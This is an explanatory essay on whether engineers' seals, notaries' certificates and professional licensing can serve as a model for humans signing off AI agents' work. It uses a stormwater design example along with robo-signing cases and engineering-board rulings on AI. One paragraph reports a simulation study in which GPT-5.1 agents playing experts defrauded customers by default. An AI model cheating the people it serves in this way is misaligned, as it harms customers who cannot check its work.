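# Professional seals and licensed signatures as a model for signing off AI agents' work

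## What a professional signature says and what stands behind it

A professional signature counts because only certain people may give it. Engineers seal building plans, auditors sign opinions on company accounts, notaries certify deeds, and in the European Union a designated expert, the Qualified Person, certifies every batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. Most people who rely on these documents cannot check them. The signers hold a licence or an office, and can lose it if they sign wrongly. AI systems now do some of the work that ends in such signatures, and the drainage of a new housing estate is a useful example of what follows.

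Suppose a developer wants to build on a field at the edge of a city. The new roofs and roads will shed rain that the field now soaks up, so the city asks for a design of the ditches, pipes and ponds that will carry the water off. The developer's consultants give the job to a group of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and using tools. These agents use rainfall databases, soil maps and hydraulic software, and in two hours they produce a full set of drawings and 60 pages of calculations. The city will accept the design only if a licensed engineer has sealed it.

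The two hours are an assumption, but the rest is close to current practice. Autodesk (2026), which sells design software, puts a typical drainage design project at 80 hours. Esri, a mapping-software company, describes a 2,000-house subdivision near Sacramento where an AI product designed the stormwater ponds automatically. The City of Colorado Springs' *Final Drainage Report Checklist* (2023) requires the engineer to sign and stamp the report before the city approves it. The report must give the capacity of streets, inlets and culverts, and must calculate runoff for at least the 5-year storm and the 100-year storm, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year.

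The engineer's approval in this story is a *sign-off*, a named person's approval without which nobody may use or release the work. The engineer gives it by making an *attestation*, a signed statement meant for others to rely on. The *seal*, or stamp, is the mark by which a licensed engineer takes professional responsibility for a document. The New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures* prescribes a circle about an inch and three quarters across, with the engineer's name and licence number inside. A *licence* is legal permission to practise a profession, which a public authority or professional body can withdraw. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes licences from certifications, which private bodies issue and which show skill but give no legal authority to work. An AI system that passed an engineering exam might earn something like a certification,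 but it would still not have a licence.

### Four assertions in one signature

The City of Colorado Springs' *Drainage Plan/Profile Checklist* (2023) includes the statement that an engineer must sign on a drainage plan. The statement consists of two sentences and a signature block, and contains four separate assertions.

| What the signature asserts | Wording on the form | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
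| Who signed | Name, signature, seal | Someone else used the engineer's stamp |
| What procedure the work followed | "prepared under my direction and supervision", and designed to the city's drainage manual | The engineer first saw the design when it was finished |
| That the content is sound | "correct to the best of my knowledge and belief" | The pipes are too small and the engineer knew, or never looked |
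| That the signer will answer for it | Acceptance of liability for the engineer's own negligence, errors or omissions | The signer has nothing to pay with and no licence to lose |

The wording on soundness is weaker than it looks, because an engineer who never opened the file knows of no mistakes in it and could truthfully call it correct to the best of his knowledge. But the engineer also claims to have directed and supervised the work, and accepts liability for negligence, which would normally include failing to look at the file. The claim about content therefore depends on the claim about procedure, which is the hardest to support when an agent has worked unattended for two hours.

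None of this guarantees that the streets will stay dry. New York's definition of the seal has the same qualification, to the best of the licensee's knowledge and ability, and measures the work against customary standards of practice. The University of Waterloo, in its notes for engineering students in Ontario, calls the seal "a mark of reliance, not a guarantee". Other professions combine the four assertions differently. For instance, a notary's certificate is mostly about who signed, while an auditor's opinion makes a claim about content based on samples.

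An ordinary ink signature, if genuine, shows only who signed. A cryptographic signature also shows whether the file has changed since. The signer's software reduces the file to a short string of digits and combines it with a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that secret key and matches the file. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, says signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signatory, and give the recipient evidence to show a third party that the signatory really signed. A design with undersized pipes would pass the same checks. If the drainage agents signed with their own key, the city could confirm which system sent the file and that nobody had tampered with it on the way, but not whether the ponds are big enough.

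An engineer's seal attests that the person in charge of the work holds a licence, and its weight does not depend on the technology used to make it. *Position Statement No. 10-0061* (2018), from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US association, treats digital, ink and imprint seals alike so long as they meet the local rules.

### Why the reader cannot do without it

The city doesn't check the 60 pages itself, partly because staff time is limited but mainly because errors in this kind of work are hard to spot. They can remain hard to spot for decades after the concrete has set.

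El Paso County's *Beacon Lite Road Improvements Drainage Report* (2024), a real report for a mile of gravel road north of Colorado Springs, shows how the calculation runs. It uses what engineers call the rational method:

$$Q = C \, i \, A$$

Here *Q* is the peak flow in cubic feet per second, *i* the rainfall intensity in inches per hour, *A* the area in acres, and *C* a coefficient for how much of the rain runs off. For the 100-year storm, the report uses a *C* of 0.95 for paved street and 0.20 for undeveloped land, and averages the two by area where a basin contains both.

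Suppose that half of the developer's site will be paved, but the agents misread a drawing and count only 30%. The correct coefficient is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575, but the agents get 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.425. The calculated flow is at least a quarter too low, and the error carries through every later page even though the arithmetic there is correct. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error, because finding it requires going back to the drawing to check how much of the site will be paved.

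The mistake won't show up quickly in the finished drains, either. In the Beacon Lite basins, the 10-year flow is roughly half the 100-year flow, so a culvert a quarter too small for the 100-year storm still carries the 10-year storm with room to spare. Residents could live beside it for a long time without trouble. Even a flood wouldn't prove the design was bad, because sound systems also flood in storms bigger than the ones they were built for.

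Economists use the term "credence goods" for services that buyers often cannot judge even after using them. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews fifteen years of research on them, covering doctors, car mechanics, taxi drivers and financial advisers. The seller can do too little (undertreatment), do too much (overtreatment), or bill for something he did not do (overcharging). The undersized culvert is undertreatment. In the standard model, given some assumptions about buyers and prices, either verifiability or liability is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Verifiability means that the buyer can see which service he got. Liability means that the seller cannot supply the cheap service where the customer needs the expensive one. Verifiability does not help the city much, because it can see that it received 60 pages of hydrology but not whether they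 are right. The city therefore has to rely on liability, and a professional signature is one way of attaching liability to a person.

It may work less well outside the model. In one experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Dentists are licensed, so a licence evidently does not stop experts from exploiting what their clients can't see, at least where the harm is small and detection is unlikely.

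The same problem appears when the experts are AI agents. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of a credence-goods market, four experts and four customers at a time. Each customer had either a big problem or a small one, and only the experts could tell which. When the agents met only once, the market mostly broke down because customers stayed away. They had good reason to, since experts on their default settings tried to defraud them where the rules allowed. Instructing the experts to care about everyone's total gains prevented the breakdown, and so did a liability rule. Over sixteen rounds, low prices drew customers in, but the default experts kept cheating.

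This is decent evidence that agents selling expert work need some outside constraint, but weaker evidence for signatures in particular. The simulation's liability rule made it impossible for an expert facing a big problem to choose the cheap treatment. Real liability is a threat that somebody may carry out years later, if the fault comes to light and a board or court takes it up.

Readers of sealed documents nevertheless act as though the threat works, and the law can support them. Professional Engineers Ontario (2019), the province's licensing body, discusses an example based on an Ontario court decision. The court dismissed a claim for damages because the defendant's building department had a policy of relying on sealed engineering documents and giving them only a cursory review. The court reasoned that a seal is a sign to officials and the public that the contents reflect professional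 knowledge and care. Relying on the seal divides the labour efficiently if the engineer has checked the contents, but otherwise it removes the only other check that might have caught an error.

### What the signer can lose

NSPE's *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023; "PE" means professional engineer) describes the stamp as both a legal representation that the engineer was in charge of the work and a certification that the work is competent. Both are backed by what the engineer could lose. An engineer who breaks the licensing rules faces discipline by the state board, up to revocation of the licence. Losing the licence means losing the income from any work that legally requires one, which for a drainage engineer may be most of their income. Even a reprimand damages the engineer's reputation with clients and colleagues. A client or neighbour can also sue for damages if the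 engineer fell below the standard of care, which NSPE defines as the care and skill that members of the profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances.

Losing a licence is more frightening than paying damages, because insurance can cover damages but can't restore a licence. NSPE suggests that firms new to sealed work consider professional liability insurance, since general liability policies usually exclude such work. An insured engineer may then bear a damages award mainly through premiums. Whether the threat of losing a licence makes people check what they sign is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how likely they are to be caught.

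### Why an agent cannot sign

An AI agent cannot legally seal work because it holds no licence, and licensing laws reserve the seal for those who do. In Ontario, an unlicensed person who uses a seal to pass for a professional engineer faces a fine of up to $10,000 for a first offence. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) alerted licensees to a noticeable national increase in plans and technical analyses made with AI tools. It enclosed a position statement from NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards, under which AI may assist professional judgment but not replace it, and licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility. The statement is guidance in Idaho, not law.

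A legislature could change the law and license software. The harder problem is that an agent has no career to lose. If a board struck a drainage agent off its register, the developer could run the same model under another name that afternoon, and it is not clear that anyone would have been penalized. The company behind the agent does have money and a reputation, and its promise to pay for flooded basements would be worth something to the residents. But that promise is a product warranty. It supplies only the last of the four assertions, and no individual would have vouched for how the work was done or whether it is right.

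### Two predictions

So a human signs, and people who think about this expect quite different things to happen next.

On one view, the signature restores the credibility that the agents lack. The engineer knows enough to ask how much of the site is road, and will ask because they could lose their licence over a wrong answer. The city does not need to know anything about AI, because it still gets a sealed design from someone it can hold to account. Professional bodies mostly reason this way. NSPE wants people who oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, requires an engineer who uses AI to be able to reproduce the output without it. Chantell Cornett, a public member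 of Arizona's licensing board, argues in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that an investigator handling a complaint should ask whether AI was the right tool, used properly and under professional oversight, by someone who accepted full responsibility for the result, rather than whether the engineer used AI at all.

The rival prediction is that engineers will rubber-stamp designs, signing them without doing the checking that the signature implies. If an engineer needs ten minutes to check a page, 60 pages take ten hours, and the agents can finish five more designs in that time. Either the engineer becomes the bottleneck and the client loses most of what the agents saved, or the engineer spends less time on each page. Most of the designs will probably be fine, which makes it easier to rush the checking.

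Long before AI, engineers were sealing work they had not closely checked. NSPE's ethics opinion *Misrepresentation* recounts Case 86-2, in which the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans prepared under his general direction. Some of the people who prepared them were licensed engineers who had not sealed the plans themselves, and others had no licence. The firm had so many projects going at once that he found it impossible to review the designs in detail, but he believed that sealing them was ethical and legal.

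## The notary's certificate: vouching for the person and not the content

The chief engineer in Case 86-2 claimed more than he had done when he sealed those plans. A US notary who certifies the signature on a contract without reading the contract has done nothing wrong. Of the four assertions in an engineer's seal, the notary makes only the one about who signed. The notary adds a narrow procedural claim, that the signer came in person, but certifies nothing about the content. Notaries are therefore a good test of how much a signature is worth when it proves only who approved something.

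State law governs notaries in the United States, and the main model for it is the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2018). The Commission consists of lawyers whom state governments appoint to draft laws that any state can adopt. It approved an earlier version in July 2010. That version tightened the rules on appearance and identification and introduced journals, according to the *Notaries Public Act* (2014), a draft report for New Jersey. The California Secretary of State's *Notary Public Handbook* (2025) explains that state's own rules, which require an applicant to be at least 18, take a six-hour course, pass an exam and a background check, and file a $15,000 bond. Six hours is little preparation for judging deeds and contracts, which notaries aren't supposed to do.

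### At the notary's desk

Suppose a woman selling her house brings the deed to a notary. The model law originally required her to appear in person and ruled out live video, because its drafters thought video gave the notary too little chance to identify her or to see whether she was competent and acting freely. The 2018 amendments allow video under conditions. Under the version in the New Mexico Legislature's *Senate Bill 12* (2021), a notary who does not know the remote signer needs either a witness's oath or two different types of "identity proofing", in which an outside service checks her personal information against public or private data. Someone must also record the session and keep the recording for at least ten years.

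Next the notary identifies her. The model law lets the notary rely on knowing her from earlier dealings. Otherwise she shows a passport or driver's licence, which may have expired up to three years ago, or brings a witness who swears to her identity.

The notary may also refuse to continue if the signer seems confused or under pressure. But the Uniform Law Commission notes in its comments that notaries have no duty to find out whether a signer is competent and willing, so a buyer who later relies on the deed can't assume that anyone checked.

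The notary does look briefly at the deed. The National Notary Association's *5 Steps California Notaries Need to Remember* (2017) tells notaries to check for blank spaces, which a fraudster could fill in later, and to identify the title and date. It adds that "glancing over the document does not mean reading it for its details."

The notary then completes a certificate giving the date, the place and what happened, and signs it only once the act is over. In California the notary signs an acknowledgment, the usual certificate for a deed, under penalty of perjury. The last step is to record the act in a journal. The model law lets each state decide whether to require one, and California does. A California entry includes the time, the type of document, the signer's signature and how the notary identified the signer, plus a thumbprint if the document is a deed or a power of attorney. Any member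 of the public who can name the parties, the type of document and the month may request a copy of the entry, for at most 30 cents a page.

### Acknowledging and swearing

The deed needs an *acknowledgment*, in which the seller declares to the notary that the signature is hers and that she signed for the purpose stated in the deed. She may have signed it at home the week before.

The other common certificate is the *jurat*, which the model law calls a verification on oath or affirmation. The signer swears that the contents of the document are true, which makes it an affidavit. In California, she has to sign in front of the notary, who puts her under oath. The state doesn't prescribe wording for the oath, but suggests asking whether she swears or affirms that the statements in the document are true.

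A jurat records the signer's claim that the document is true, not the notary's. California prints the same notice on both certificates, warning that the notary verifies the signer's identity and "not the truthfulness, accuracy, or validity of that document". If the seller swears to a lie, she may have committed perjury, but a notary who took the oath properly has certified nothing false.

Notaries come closest to checking content when they certify a copy, since they must compare it with the original and confirm that it is full and accurate. They can still certify a faithful copy of a false invoice, because they don't check whether the original is true.

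In the civil-law systems of much of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary is a trained lawyer who drafts the deed, advises the parties and should refuse to authenticate a transaction that breaks the law. Immigrants to the United States may therefore mistake a notary public for a *notario publico* and ask for legal help that the notary has no authority to give. To prevent this confusion, the Uniform Law Commission bars notaries who are not attorneys from using that title, and California notaries may not choose which legal form a customer needs. A civil-law notary's signature is nearer to an engineer's seal because the signer has shaped at least the legal side of the content, though neither kind of notary would know the physical condition of a property being sold.

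### Ten thousand documents a month

In 2010 American courts discovered foreclosure affidavits in which both the oath and the notary's certificate were false, a practice the press came to call "robo-signing". Courts handle foreclosures in 23 states. American Banker's *GMAC's Woes Put Foreclosure Bungles Back in Spotlight* explains that lenders in those states use affidavits to state facts such as the loan balance and the missed payments. An employee swears to personal knowledge of the facts, and a notary certifies the oath. One of the employees who signed at GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial, was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team in Pennsylvania.

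A homeowner's lawyer questioned Jeffrey Stephan in a Florida case in December 2009. Stephan estimated that his team brought him "a round number of 10,000" documents a month (*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, 2009). Six months later, in a Maine case, he put the number at 6,000 to 8,000, with about 400 new requests arriving each day (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, 2010).

If Stephan worked 21 eight-hour days a month and did nothing else, he had about one minute for each of 10,000 documents. The ABA Journal, citing the *Washington Post*, put the figure at a minute and a half, which would take 250 hours a month. At 400 documents per eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds for each.

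Stephan testified that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). That is hard to believe, because at five minutes each, 96 affidavits would fill his day and leave no time for the other 304 documents. But he also signed deeds and mortgage transfers, which may have taken him a few seconds each, so the claim could still be true if affidavits were a small share of what he signed.

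He did compare the principal, interest, late charges and escrow with the company's computer system, and he checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign for the company concerned. But he didn't read every paragraph or check the exhibits, although in the Maine affidavit he had sworn that a true copy of the loan note was attached. He had also sworn that the loan records were under his "custody and control", by which he meant that he could look at them on a computer. He knew that judges relied on the affidavits he signed, but he agreed that he did not know whether anything in them was true apart from the balances and the due date.

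No one on his team checked the information either. His staff printed what outside lawyers had uploaded and filled in his name. In Florida he explained that they relied on the lawyers to get the information right. As he understood it, GMAC had told the lawyers which company to foreclose for, so on that point GMAC was relying on its own information.

About six notaries worked in Stephan's department. They kept logs, and GMAC paid for its notaries' commissions, which the Uniform Law Commission regards as compatible with a notary's duties. But Stephan did not appear before them. His staff took the signed affidavits to the notaries, and he thought notaries often completed their certificates the day after he signed. In the Florida case, he concluded that he must have signed one mortgage transfer on 3 March 2009. The notary had certified that he personally appeared on the 4th, and he could not recall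 whether he had.

### Two false claims

In a statement that appears in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, GMAC described the problem as a procedural error involving two requirements: signing in the physical presence of a notary and signing with direct personal knowledge. It maintained that the contents of the affidavits were factually accurate.

The company was right to list the two defects separately, because it could have fixed either one alone. If it had moved a notary's desk next to Stephan's cubicle, the certificates could all have been true, but the courts would still have received affidavits he had not read. If he had studied every file but kept sending the papers across the department, the affidavits would have come from a witness who knew the facts, but the notary's certificates would still have been false. Stephan's lack of knowledge was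 the worse defect for the homeowner, because the false certificates did not mislead anyone about who had signed. The signature was genuine, and the notaries presumably knew whose it was.

GMAC may also have been right about the figures, which Stephan had at least compared with its system. But courts ask for sworn evidence so that they don't have to take a company's word for what is in its files, and after the depositions, GMAC's word was most of what they had.

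Signing in front of a notary would have mattered more at DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders. Its staff signed in other people's names, and notaries certified the signatures. A notary who insisted on seeing the named signer and an identity card would have exposed the false identity. The founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to a fraud conspiracy in 2012 and received a five-year prison sentence the next year.

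Ally halted evictions in 23 states after Stephan's testimony became widely known. In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion agreement with the five largest mortgage servicers (HUD, *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement*, 2012). The servicers, which collect loan payments, were Bank of America, J.P. Morgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally (Justice Department, *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*). The deal covered abuses in loan servicing as well as in foreclosure, so the $25 billion was not for the false signatures alone. Kim's *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal* (2012) reports that $1.5 billion of it was for about 750,000 borrowers, or about $2,000 each.

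The law sets much smaller sums for an individual notary. California can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for a wilfully false acknowledgment, and the notary's $15,000 bond would cover little of the loss on a house, though the notary is personally liable for the rest. The state can also revoke the commission, which probably hurts a bank employee who notarizes on the side less than losing a licence hurts an engineer.

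### A notary's certificate for agents' work

An AI agent could not use a notary itself, because the model law allows only an "individual" to appear, acknowledge or swear, and defines an individual as a human being. A person would have to go before the notary on the company's behalf, which the law calls signing in a representative capacity.

A notary's certificate on an approval of agents' work would be good evidence of who the approver was, but weaker evidence of their authority. California notaries may not certify that a signer holds the position she claims. Stephan signed some documents as a vice president of MERS, a company that holds mortgages in its own name for lenders, although MERS neither paid nor trained him. Anyone relying on the approval would need separate proof that the approver was entitled to launch the agents or accept their work.

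Most of the notary's steps have a counterpart in software. Appearing in person would mean that the approver identifies herself again at each approval, using a method that agents cannot operate. This matters because people give agents access to their accounts to get work done. A notary may not let anyone else use the stamp, and leaving a signing key where an agent can reach it is much like lending out the stamp. The rule against blank spaces would mean approving only finished files, and a cryptographic signature would reveal any later change. The journal would record who approved which version, and when.

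If basements flooded and the consultants denied that anyone had approved the drainage plans, the city could use such a record to show who did. The record could also show who set the agents to work, if that person had signed the instructions, but it would not show whether the pipes are big enough.

The city could ask for something more like a jurat, in which the engineer swears that he checked the paved area against the drawings. This might prompt him to do the check, and it would give a court a specific statement to test. But Stephan's affidavits also contained specific statements, which lawyers had written for him and he signed without reading. Agents that can write 60 pages of hydrology can also write the engineer's sworn statement, and he might sign that without reading it too.

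The notary's journal might do more good than the oath. GMAC's notaries kept logs, and if those logs were complete, anyone could have worked out Stephan's 72-second average by counting a day's entries, without deposing him. Similarly, if the record shows one engineer approving five 60-page designs in an hour, the city knows that he did not check them, though a slower pace wouldn't prove that he had.

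## The engineer's seal: control over work done by others

Unlike a notary, an engineer who seals a drainage plan claims to have produced it or been in charge of the people who did. The legal term for that control is *responsible charge*. The *Model Law* (2023), a template for state legislatures from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, defines it as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work.

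Those five words leave a lot open, so NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023) turns them into a test with four conditions. The engineer must meet all of them and document having done so:

1. The client brings the job to the engineer or to someone at the engineer's firm.
2. The engineer supervises the preparation of the documents and has input into them before they are complete.
3. The engineer reviews the final documents.
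4. The engineer has the authority to make any necessary changes to the final documents, and makes them.

The same conditions apply to remote work, so the engineer does not have to sit beside the people drawing the plans. An engineer in charge of an 80-hour drainage project does not watch a junior colleague for all 80 hours.

NSPE, the engineers' association, is stricter about timing. Its position statement, *Responsible Charge*, requires the engineer to be actively involved "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions personally or through others whom the engineer directs and controls. Someone who reviews drawings after they are prepared, "without involvement in the design and development process", is not in responsible charge.

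Even a careful review can miss errors if it comes late, which is one reason to reject it. In the drainage example, the agents assume that 30% of the site will be paved when the real figure is half. An engineer who had discussed the street layout with the developer would know the right figure, but a late reviewer would have to think to question a number that already looks settled. People are also tempted to let errors pass when a review comes late, because correcting one figure can mean resizing every pipe downstream. This second reason is weaker for agents, which can redo the whole design in another two hours.

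NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on how the association's code applies to particular cases, has applied the rule even to well-qualified reviewers. NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Documents* describes a case involving an engineer with long experience of fire sprinkler layouts. A contractor had developed a layout alone, and the Board concluded that the engineer should decline to review and seal it and should instead start the design himself, beginning with the hazards and the possible ways of protecting against them. The same reasoning would apply if a group of AI agents had developed the layout.

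Watching the work is also not enough to put an engineer in charge of it. In NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping*, an engineer had monitored the progress of a design and knew who had done which parts, but the Board still saw unanswered questions about who was responsible for the design. By that standard, an engineer who spent two hours reading the drainage agents' log as it scrolled past would not be in charge of their work.

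Some states use looser wording. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge*, the engineer either makes the engineering decisions or "reviews and approves" them, which makes it easier for a reviewer to qualify. The State of Minnesota's test is whether the person's professional skill and judgment "are embodied in the document". This test is useful for agents' work because an engineer can read every page of a design without putting any of their own judgment into it.

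### Plan stamping

An engineer who seals work without having been in responsible charge of it commits *plan stamping*. NSPE's *Responsible Charge Sealing Drawings* calls the practice unethical, and licensing boards punish it.

In the US Virgin Islands, a licensee named Callwood prepared surveys that carried the seal of another licensee, Nadal. According to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, Callwood testified that a student had made the seal on a computer, misspelling Nadal's name, and that it was embedded in the boilerplate drawings he used for all his surveys, so each new survey started with the seal already on it. Callwood argued that "everyone does it", but the board found this claim unsupported. It also concluded that Nadal knew, partly because he had admitted in 2019 that he was stamping surveys for Callwood. The board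 suspended both licences for six months and ordered both men to take an eight-hour ethics course.

A Kentucky engineer received a lighter penalty for sealing a plan prepared by a drafting technician who was not under his control. He hadn't heard of the project until someone asked him to sign. According to *A Tough Lesson*, published by PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, he received a $5,000 fine and had to take a 60-hour ethics course.

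A board can punish an engineer for plan stamping even if every dimension on the plan is right, because the engineer has falsely claimed control over the work. GMAC defended its foreclosure affidavits by saying that their contents were accurate, but that defence would not help an engineer.

### A checked report and a skimmed design

The Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, a licensed environmental engineer, had two jobs for Client W. One was a report on an organic compound that regulators were starting to worry about, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had observed for more than a year. The other was plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor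 who used to check the drafts had just retired. So Engineer A used AI for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool the engineer had never used.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the result with a few prompts, and then checked it thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, searching for text copied from other sources, and adjusting some of the wording. Engineer A marked the report as a draft, sealed it, and sent it to the client without mentioning AI. The client found it satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it, one much more polished than the other.

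The design got only a cursory review and some adjustments for site conditions. The client found misaligned dimensions, and the design lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The Board reached three conclusions:

- **The report was partly ethical.** The engineer was competent and had checked the text well enough to keep it under their direction and control. But they had put the client's private information into the AI tool without permission, and had not documented the necessary technical citations.
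- **The design was unethical because of how the engineer used the tool.** Using AI-assisted drafting was acceptable in itself. Sealing the result without having maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output was not.
- **The engineer had no duty to disclose the AI,** unless the contract required it. The Board nevertheless suggested that engineers consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

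Parts of the opinion are weak. On disclosure, the Board argued that AI had shaped both documents so much that the duty to give credit called for disclosing its use, but then concluded that there was no duty to disclose. On confidentiality, the Board treated entering data into an open-source AI tool as much the same as publishing it, but an engineer can run open-source software on their own computer without sharing any data.

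The more important difficulty is timing. In both jobs the AI produced a draft and the engineer reviewed it afterwards. The Board quoted NSPE's rule against late review only when it condemned the design, though a strict reading of the rule would seem to apply to the report as well. In practice, the difference between the two documents was how thoroughly the engineer had checked them.

There are ways to reconcile this. Engineer A knew the site, gathered the material and steered the draft with prompts, and so had some involvement in its development. A report also consists largely of facts that someone can look up, while a design involves many decisions. The Board compared AI to an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints beforehand, challenge the result, and accept it only once satisfied that it meets professional standards. If that is the standard, an engineer could be in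 responsible charge of agents they did not watch, provided they had defined the problem and checked the design as thoroughly as Engineer A checked the report.

It is also worth noticing that the client caught the design errors, which the city in the drainage example could not count on doing.

The Board's precedent was NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6, 1990), which concerned computer-assisted drafting and design software. One engineer had sealed documents he prepared with the software, and another had sealed documents that people under his direction prepared with it. The Board found both practices ethical so long as the engineer had checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail". It also warned that engineers might accept a solution they had neither prepared nor fully understood because they trusted the system and it had worked before. The Board predicted that artificial intelligence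 would soon follow.

To reach that position, the Board had to loosen its ruling in Case 86-2 on a chief engineer who had sealed his staff's plans because he had too many projects to review them in detail. It had originally found this unethical, reading the code so literally that an engineer would have had to do all the work personally. Many engineers objected that this clashed with ordinary practice. In 1990 the Board agreed that the code should reflect prevailing practice and not impose an impossible standard, and it accepted sealing other people's plans after a reasonably detailed check. The chief engineer would still have had a problem, since he had no time for a detailed check. But if it becomes normal to seal agents' designs after a light review, engineers could use the Board's reasoning to argue that the code should follow practice again.

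### What the boards now require

NCEES members adopted a position statement on AI in 2025 (NCEES, 2025). The statement, number 6.10, urges boards to write their own specific guidelines or rules, according to the text that the Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent to its licensees. NCEES has been slower to change its model law and rules. *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (NCEES, 2026) includes 13 motions from the committee responsible for them, and none concerns seals or responsible charge.

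Some boards had already issued guidance. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) responded to many questions from engineers and surveyors. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved guidelines in July 2025. In Canada, PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, followed with its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026). The table applies all three to an engineer who lets the drainage agents run unattended for two hours and then checks everything they produced.

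| Guidance | What the engineer must do | Is a full check afterwards enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors | Review the output for completeness and accuracy, and use AI only in fields they already know | Yes, under the AI guidance taken alone |
| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | Oversee and validate all critical processes, check outputs independently before use, and document methods, data and assumptions | Unclear, because "overseeing" may mean more than checking |
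| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | Verify the input data, supervise work in progress, keep detailed records, and be able to reproduce the output without AI | No, the engineer must also take part along the way |
| PEGNL | Verify outputs independently, keep auditable records of tools and checks, and disclose AI that materially affects the work | Probably, with the records and the disclosure |

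The Texas board treated AI like any other software and decided that its existing rules were adequate. This makes its guidance look the most permissive, but those rules also restrict which work an engineer may seal. In November 2025 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) listed a violation by a Houston engineer who had sealed work outside three permitted categories: work he had done himself, work under his direct supervision, and standard specifications that he had reviewed and selected. A Texas engineer who carefully checked the drainage agents' output would still have to explain how it counted as his own work or work he had supervised.

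North Carolina's guidelines require engineers to be able to reproduce the output independently "from any AI program", which leaves them free to use ordinary hydraulic software. Any competent drainage engineer can recalculate the peak flows that way. Reproducing a pond layout that the agents had picked from thousands of alternatives would be harder. The engineer could confirm that the layout works but might never have arrived at it. The guidelines require only the ability to reproduce the output, so an engineer who could easily have found the mistake about the paved area but never looked would pass this part of the test.

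The state's stronger safeguard is to insist that the engineer be involved during the work. The engineer should have the authority to change or reject work in progress, and should use it "throughout the development of the work". Agents that run from the first prompt to the finished file without stopping give the engineer no chance to do that.

PEGNL gives the most specific guidance on the tools. It says engineers should try a tool on problems with known answers, look for the conditions under which it fails, and record the results. For the drainage agents, this could mean giving them an existing subdivision whose correct design is already known. PEGNL accepts that such verification may not be fully practical for tools built on large language models, because engineers cannot inspect their inner workings, and expects closer human review of the output to compensate. Engineers cannot blame the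 software in a disciplinary hearing. One weakness is that the guideline allows engineers to verify output by "traditional methods or professional judgment", so someone who only glanced at the 60 pages and thought they looked right might claim to have used professional judgment.

Whether an engineer can be in responsible charge of two hours of unwatched work depends mostly on what happened before and during those hours. Suppose the engineer gives the agents the land-use plan, the design storms and the points where water may leave the site. The agents must stop after mapping the drainage basins and choosing runoff coefficients. The engineer checks their work, changes the paved share from 30% to 50%, and lets them size the pipes and ponds. At the end, the engineer reviews the whole design and makes corrections. This engineer would plausibly meet all four of NCEES's conditions, despite being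 absent for most of the two hours.

Another engineer might type a one-line request and do nothing more until the design is finished. They would fail NSPE's test however carefully they then read the design, and would probably fail NCEES's second condition too, unless the request itself counted as supervision and input. In Minnesota's terms, the document would embody hardly any of their skill and judgment.

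Even the first engineer has less control over agents than a supervisor usually has over people. A junior engineer who is unsure about the paved area may well ask, but agents may pick a figure and carry on. The first engineer therefore has to guess in advance which decisions the agents should stop and ask about.

### Adopting a finished design

Some state rules let engineers seal work they had no part in developing. Utah's statute, in the copy published by the legal site Counsel Stack, allows the late review that NSPE rejects. An engineer may seal a plan that another licensed engineer or architect prepared, in Utah or any other state. The engineer must first perform "a thorough review" for compliance with the law and the standards of the profession, and must make any necessary corrections before submitting the final plan.

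This procedure is easy to defend when a licensed engineer prepared the plan, because two trained engineers are then accountable for it and each has a licence to lose. But the statute also applies it to plans by "a person exempt from licensure", where the reviewer may be the only professional involved. Utah therefore already accepts a thorough review on its own in some cases, and a developer might ask why the drainage agents should be treated differently.

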